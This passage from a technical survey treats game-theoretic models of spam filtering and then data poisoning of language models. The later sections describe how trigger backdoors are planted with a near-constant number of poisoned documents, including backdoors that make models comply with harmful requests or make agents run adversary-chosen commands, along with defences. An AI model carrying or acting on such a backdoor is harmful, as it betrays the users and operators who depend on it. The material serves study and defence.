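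The second test used no artificial tampering. The researchers trained the filters on older mail, divided the later mail of each collection into 20 periods, and compared the filters in each period. Nash logistic regression did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 of the 80 periods and significantly worse in 5. A Nash version of the SVM did better in 57 periods, and worse in 3, than a filter designed for the worst case, in which spammers delete the 25 words whose removal from each message most harms the filter. These results support the view that it is too pessimistic to model spammers as purely hostile.

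The result is weaker evidence that spammers play the equilibrium, because mail changes over several years for many reasons, and a more strongly regularised filter may cope better with all of these changes. On TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, the methods performed about equally well. The advantage also shrank as the training set grew, and finding the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

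### When the adversary sees the model first

A simultaneous-move game models an adversary that has to guess what the filter looks like. If the adversary can test its messages against the finished filter, the learner is the leader in a Stackelberg game. In the threshold game, a learner that leads with a threshold of 0.5 has a risk of 0.15, because the spammers respond by disguising their messages. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes disguise pointless and reduces the risk to 0.05.

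Brückner and Scheffer published a Stackelberg version of their prediction game in 2011. The adversary has a convex loss and a penalty that grows with the square of each change it makes, so it has exactly one best reply to any filter. The learner can therefore calculate this reply in advance and choose the weights that do best against it.

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, drop the assumption of a single best reply. Their adversary chooses parameters θ that control how often each word occurs in its messages. If S(w) is the set of parameters that serve the adversary best against the weights w, and F is the learner's total loss on the fixed and adversarial data, the learner solves

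min over w, max over θ in S(w), of F(w, θ).

In the pessimistic model, the adversary chooses the reply that best serves its own aim, and the learner assumes the worst only when several replies serve that aim equally well. If disguise cost the spammers exactly 0.15 in the threshold game, they would be indifferent between using it and not using it at a threshold of 0.5. An optimistic learner would expect no disguise and choose 0.5, while a pessimistic one would expect a risk of 0.15 and choose 0.4.

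| | Static game (2012) | Stackelberg game (2011) | Pessimistic game (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of moves | Simultaneous | Learner first | Learner first |
| Adversary's choice | A change to each training input | A change to each training input | How often each word occurs |
| Charge for changing data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adversary's best reply | Unique | Unique | May have ties |

Benfield and colleagues tested their model on about 68,000 e-mails and 3.2 million Amazon product reviews, some of them fake. They report significantly better predictions on later data than the 2011 model. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from pessimism. Their proof that ties occur uses two settings of θ that generate exactly the same messages, so the learner's loss is the same in the worst case as in the best. The improvement may instead come from the adversary's greater freedom to write new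 messages. The solution method also finds only points that satisfy necessary conditions for an optimum, so the weights it finds may not be the best.

### Unknown costs and the Bayesian reply

Brückner and colleagues state that following the equilibrium in these games is rational only if both players know both cost functions and all available actions. A filter's owner rarely knows what disguising a message costs a spammer, and providers do not publish what a blocked message costs them.

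The researchers tried to estimate the adversary's parameter λ_A from data by training on the 2,000 oldest messages and comparing values on the next 2,000. The choice of λ_A made almost no difference on those messages but had a much stronger effect on later mail. They concluded that λ_A is hard to estimate without labelled data from the future or outside knowledge of the adversary, and used a fixed value in the remaining experiments. They could estimate the learner's own parameter λ_L reasonably well.

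A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to the adversary's possible costs and minimises its expected loss. In the threshold game with the learner as leader, suppose that disguise costs the spammers 0.05 with probability q and otherwise costs too much to be worthwhile. A threshold of 0.5 then has an expected risk of 0.15q, and a threshold of 0.4 has a risk of 0.05 in either case, so the learner should choose 0.4 only if q is above 1/3. At q = 0.2, it would choose 0.5, with an expected risk of 0.03, whereas a learner that prepared for the worst case would choose 0.4, with a risk of 0.05.

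Michael Großhans, Christoph Sawade, Brückner and Scheffer worked out such a game for regression, the prediction of numbers instead of labels, in 2013 and gave conditions for a unique equilibrium. In their game the adversary knows its own costs, while the learner has only a probability distribution over them. Bayesian games usually assume that the adversary knows the learner's probabilities. David Ríos Insua and colleagues drop this assumption in an approach called adversarial risk analysis. The learner simulates the adversary's decision many times, with different guesses about its aims and knowledge, to estimate the probability of each possible attack. It then chooses the prediction with the lowest expected loss.

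The Bayesian approach gives up the worst-case guarantee. If disguise turns out to be easy, the learner that assumed q = 0.2 has a risk of 0.15, three times that of the cautious learner. The approach also requires probabilities, and the failed attempt to estimate λ_A suggests that past mail contains little information about them.

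## Poisoned pretraining data for language models

A large language model learns mostly from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. An adversary can therefore add documents to the model's training data without access to the developer's systems, much as a spammer can write part of a spam filter's training sample.

### Pretraining as risk minimisation

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, each example consists of some text x and the token y that follows it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its log loss depends only on the probability it gave to y. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) defines the expected risk as the average of this loss over clean text. Pretraining lowers the average loss on the training text,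 so it is a form of ERM in which a neural network's parameters θ determine the hypothesis.

Researchers usually report this average as perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss. An average loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, the same as if the model assigned equal probability to 20 possible tokens at each step.

Pretraining only approximates the ERM of the theory. Neighbouring tokens are not independent draws, and the training program doesn't find the exact minimum. It works through the text in batches and adjusts the parameters slightly after each one. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal after an earlier language model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset so that it follows instructions and refuses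 harmful requests.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests can miss it. Unlike the targeted adversary, an adversary with a backdoor needs only one tampered sample to attack any input to which it can add the trigger.

Earlier experiments assumed that the adversary controls a fixed share of the training data. In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. At that share, an adversary would have to poison 260 million tokens to attack a model trained on 260 billion, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models and their training sets grew.

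### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model regardless of its size. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in total.

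Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after the trigger because they could measure this effect during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would show only after the model had learned to refuse them. To test the attack, they let each model continue 300 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated.

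With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, a steadily smaller share of the training data as the models grew:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
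| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The models also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

In a second series of experiments, the researchers planted a backdoor in a half-pretrained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The backdoor switched the model's output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. It took somewhat more examples when many fell into the same batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive adjustments. On eight standard tests, a backdoored model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

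The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. For Llama, they fitted the success rate with k poisoned examples out of n as

0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ).

By this formula, an 80 per cent success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The formula only describes these runs, since Souly and colleagues note that many other formulas would fit them about as well.

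Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and of little use to most adversaries. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they did not determine whether more complex behaviours need more data.

### Why a vanishing share can be enough

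Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Splitting the risk suggests a further explanation, which is an inference from the theory of ERM and not one of their results. Let ρ be the share of inputs that contain the trigger. The expected risk is then

R(h) = (1 − ρ)R₀(h) + ρR₁(h),

where R₀ is the average loss on inputs without the trigger and R₁ is the average loss on inputs with it. In ordinary text ρ is practically zero, so clean data contain almost no information about R₁. The poisoned documents supply nearly all the training examples with the trigger. If the hypothesis class is rich enough to treat the two kinds of input separately, more clean text improves the fit on the first kind without changing which behaviour fits the second kind best.

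Suppose that k poisoned documents show the planted behaviour after the trigger, while c genuine documents contain the trigger and continue normally. To minimise log loss, the model must give the planted behaviour a probability of k/(k + c) after the trigger. If c is zero, this probability is 1, however large the training set is. But suppose that one genuine document in 10,000 contains the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the probability is then 71 per cent in a training set of a million genuine documents and only 2.4 per cent in one of 100 million. A constant number of poisoned documents is therefore enough as the training set grows only if genuine text almost never contains the trigger.

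The 2η bound for the 0–1 loss gives no protection here, because it limits the average error over the clean distribution, where the trigger hardly ever occurs.

This argument does not explain why 250 documents worked and 100 did not, since an exact minimiser could learn the behaviour from one. The threshold must depend on how the training program adjusts the parameters. Regularisation should also help larger models resist the backdoor. If learning the backdoor lowered the loss on each poisoned token by 5, the average over the whole training set would fall by 0.00018 for the smallest model and by 0.000008 for the largest. A fixed penalty for complexity could outweigh the gain for the largest model but not for the smallest. The experiments showed no such effect up to 13 billion parameters. One possible reason is that each batch containing a poisoned document moves the parameters towards the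 backdoor, and later clean text does little to reverse the change. When Souly and colleagues continued to train Pythia on clean text alone, the backdoor weakened only slowly.

### Larger models, agents and defences

*Gaperon* (2025) reports similar backdoors in a family of English–French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Triggers switched the output from English to French or German with over 89 per cent accuracy in the smallest model and over 98 per cent in the other two. However, the developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The result therefore extends the range of model sizes studied, but does not test whether the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly constant as models grow.

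Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, a successful attack made the agent issue a command chosen by the adversary. One trigger was a rare string that the adversary must place where the agent will read it, and the other was ordinary text that can occur naturally on the victim's computer. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if it worked in at least one of 32 attempts:

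| Parameters | Success with ordinary text as trigger | Success with a rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models also did as well as a clean one on general tests, with averages of 58.5 and 58.3 per cent.

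The number of poisoned documents mattered much more here than would be expected from the gibberish attack, for which 250 were enough. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the attack on the largest model worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single run. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

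The agents' backdoors survived clean post-training, but Souly and colleagues almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor in Pythia by briefly fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples. The splitting of the risk may explain the difference. The fine-tuning examples showed the model answering German questions in English, which directly opposed the planted behaviour, while ordinary post-training for an agent contains nothing about a trigger the developer does not know.

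The developer has an advantage because, as Souly and colleagues note, the adversary must choose its documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. But a data filter has to catch almost all the poisoned documents. If a backdoor takes 250 documents, a filter that removes 90 per cent of them raises the number the adversary must plant to 2,500, still a tiny share of a large training set. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. The developer can isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, limit its permissions and require a person to confirm risky commands. These measures don't depend on knowing the trigger, but they offer less protection when the harm lies in the text the model produces.

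### Damage to clean text

An adversary may instead want to make the whole model worse. Halder and colleagues measured this damage in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on roughly 9 to 40 billion tokens. They inserted text that turned into gibberish or French after a trigger, in larger shares than backdoor researchers usually use. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one with the same design, number of tokens and training schedule, and they compared the two on clean text. Their measure is

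Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model)/(perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

When Δ is small, it nearly equals the difference in log loss, so it approximates the rise in clean risk that the tampering caused. In the experiments, Δ was roughly proportional to ηᵃ, where η is the poisoned share of the tokens and a is not a whole number.

This is surprising, because a smooth objective should give an exponent of 2. Take a model with a single parameter θ, and let L be its loss on clean text and Q its loss on poisoned text. Training on the mixture minimises

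(1 − η)L(θ) + ηQ(θ).

Let θ₀ be the value that minimises L. The slope of L is zero there, and its curvature is some positive number H. Let g be the slope of Q at the same point. For small η, the slope of the mixture near θ₀ is approximately H(θ − θ₀) + ηg, which is zero when

θ − θ₀ = −ηg/H.

The poison thus shifts the parameter by an amount proportional to η. But near its minimum the clean loss rises only with the square of the shift, by

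½H(ηg/H)² = η²g²/(2H).

Doubling η therefore quadruples the damage. Suppose two words follow a certain phrase equally often in clean text, while the poisoned text always uses the first. With ample data, the model gives the first word a probability of 0.5 + η/2, and its clean log loss rises by about η²/2. The increase is 0.0002 when η is 2 per cent and 0.0008 when it is 4 per cent.

Halder and colleagues prove the general version for any number of parameters. They assume that the poisoned text stays the same as η changes, that both losses are analytic (a power series describes them near the optimum), and that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction there. Under these assumptions, only whole-number powers of η can appear, and the first power drops out because the clean loss is flat at its minimum.

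If training stops before the minimum, or the test text differs from the training text, the clean loss has a nonzero gradient and a term proportional to η returns. The comparison may add another linear term, because the poisoned model is trained on less clean text than the clean model when both process the same number of tokens. The sum of a linear and a quadratic term has a local exponent of 1.5 where the two are equal. A fractional exponent over a narrow range of η is therefore weak evidence against a smooth objective.

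The exponent started near 1, then fell during training in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. At the end of a standard training run, both the exponent and the constant in front of ηᵃ were higher for larger models.

### Rare examples and fractional exponents

Halder and colleagues propose that the fractional exponents come from rare but very informative examples. They demonstrate the mechanism in a regression problem that they can solve exactly. Each clean example carries information about one of many features, and its strength U has a heavy tail:

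P(U > t) = t^(−q) for t above 1.

With a tail parameter of q = 3, one example in a thousand is more than ten times as strong as the weakest. The learner clips the influence of extreme examples at a level τ to stop them from dominating. Raising τ preserves more of the information in rare examples but lets poisoned ones do more damage, since their influence is as large as the clipping allows. The learner picks the τ with the lowest clean risk.

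The best result depends on how many examples there are for each feature. If there are very many, every feature receives some poison in proportion to η. Clipping distorts the estimates by an amount of order τ^(−(q−1)), the poison distorts them by an amount of order ητ, and the excess risk is the square of the total. The two distortions balance when τ is of order η^(−1/q), which gives an excess risk of order

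η^(2 − 2/q).

If there are only a few examples per feature, most features receive no poison at all, but a single poisoned example can spoil the estimate for the feature it hits. A share of the features proportional to η then has a squared error of order τ², so the poison costs ητ² in total, while clipping costs τ^(−q). These balance when τ is of order η^(−1/(q+2)), and the excess risk is of order

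η^(q/(q+2)).

For q = 3, the exponents are 1.33 and 0.6:

| Model | Exponent | Effect of doubling η | Effect of cutting η to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth objective | 2 | Damage × 4 | Damage ÷ 10,000 |
| Heavy tail, many examples per feature | 1.33 | Damage × 2.5 | Damage ÷ 460 |
| Heavy tail, few examples per feature | 0.6 | Damage × 1.5 | Damage ÷ 16 |

At the lower exponent, removing most of the poison from the data helps much less than it would with a smooth objective.

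The two results differ in the order of limits. The exponent is 1.33 if the number of examples per feature goes to infinity before η goes to zero, and 0.6 if that number stays fixed while η goes to zero. A real sample has a finite number of examples per feature, so the exponent of 1.33 should apply only while η is large enough for a typical feature to receive at least one poisoned example. Simulations with q between 1.5 and 4 matched both formulas.

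The link to language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a finite time works like clipping, because the model learns slowly in directions where the loss has little curvature. If these directions follow a heavy-tailed distribution, the exponent can be fractional. They found signs of such a distribution in one model with 168 million parameters, but they describe the connection as a modelling hypothesis. The values 0.6 and 1.33 come from the regression problem, not from measurements of a language model.

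### Two different payoffs

Souly and colleagues measure the model's behaviour on inputs with the trigger, which corresponds to R₁, and find that the number of poisoned documents determines it. Halder and colleagues measure R₀, the risk on clean text, as a function of the poisoned share of the training data. The results are compatible because the adversaries have different payoffs.

For the largest model in the backdoor study, 250 documents correspond to an η of 0.0000016. Even if the relative rise in clean perplexity were as large as η, it would be less than two parts in a million, far too small for ordinary tests to detect. The backdoor still works because its success does not depend on the average over clean text.

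The poisoned text in the second study also contained triggers. If a model handled inputs with and without the trigger completely separately, its quality on clean text would fall only because it had trained on less clean text. If the measured damage is larger than that drop, the separation is incomplete, perhaps because both behaviours share the same parameters and training time.

An adversary that wants to lower a model's overall quality needs far more text. To reach an η of 1 per cent in a training set of 260 billion tokens, it must supply 2.6 billion tokens, about 6,200 times as many as the 250 documents contain, and this amount grows in proportion to the training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors that an adversary could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia. In Dolma, a common pretraining collection, that would be about 0.27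 per cent of the data.
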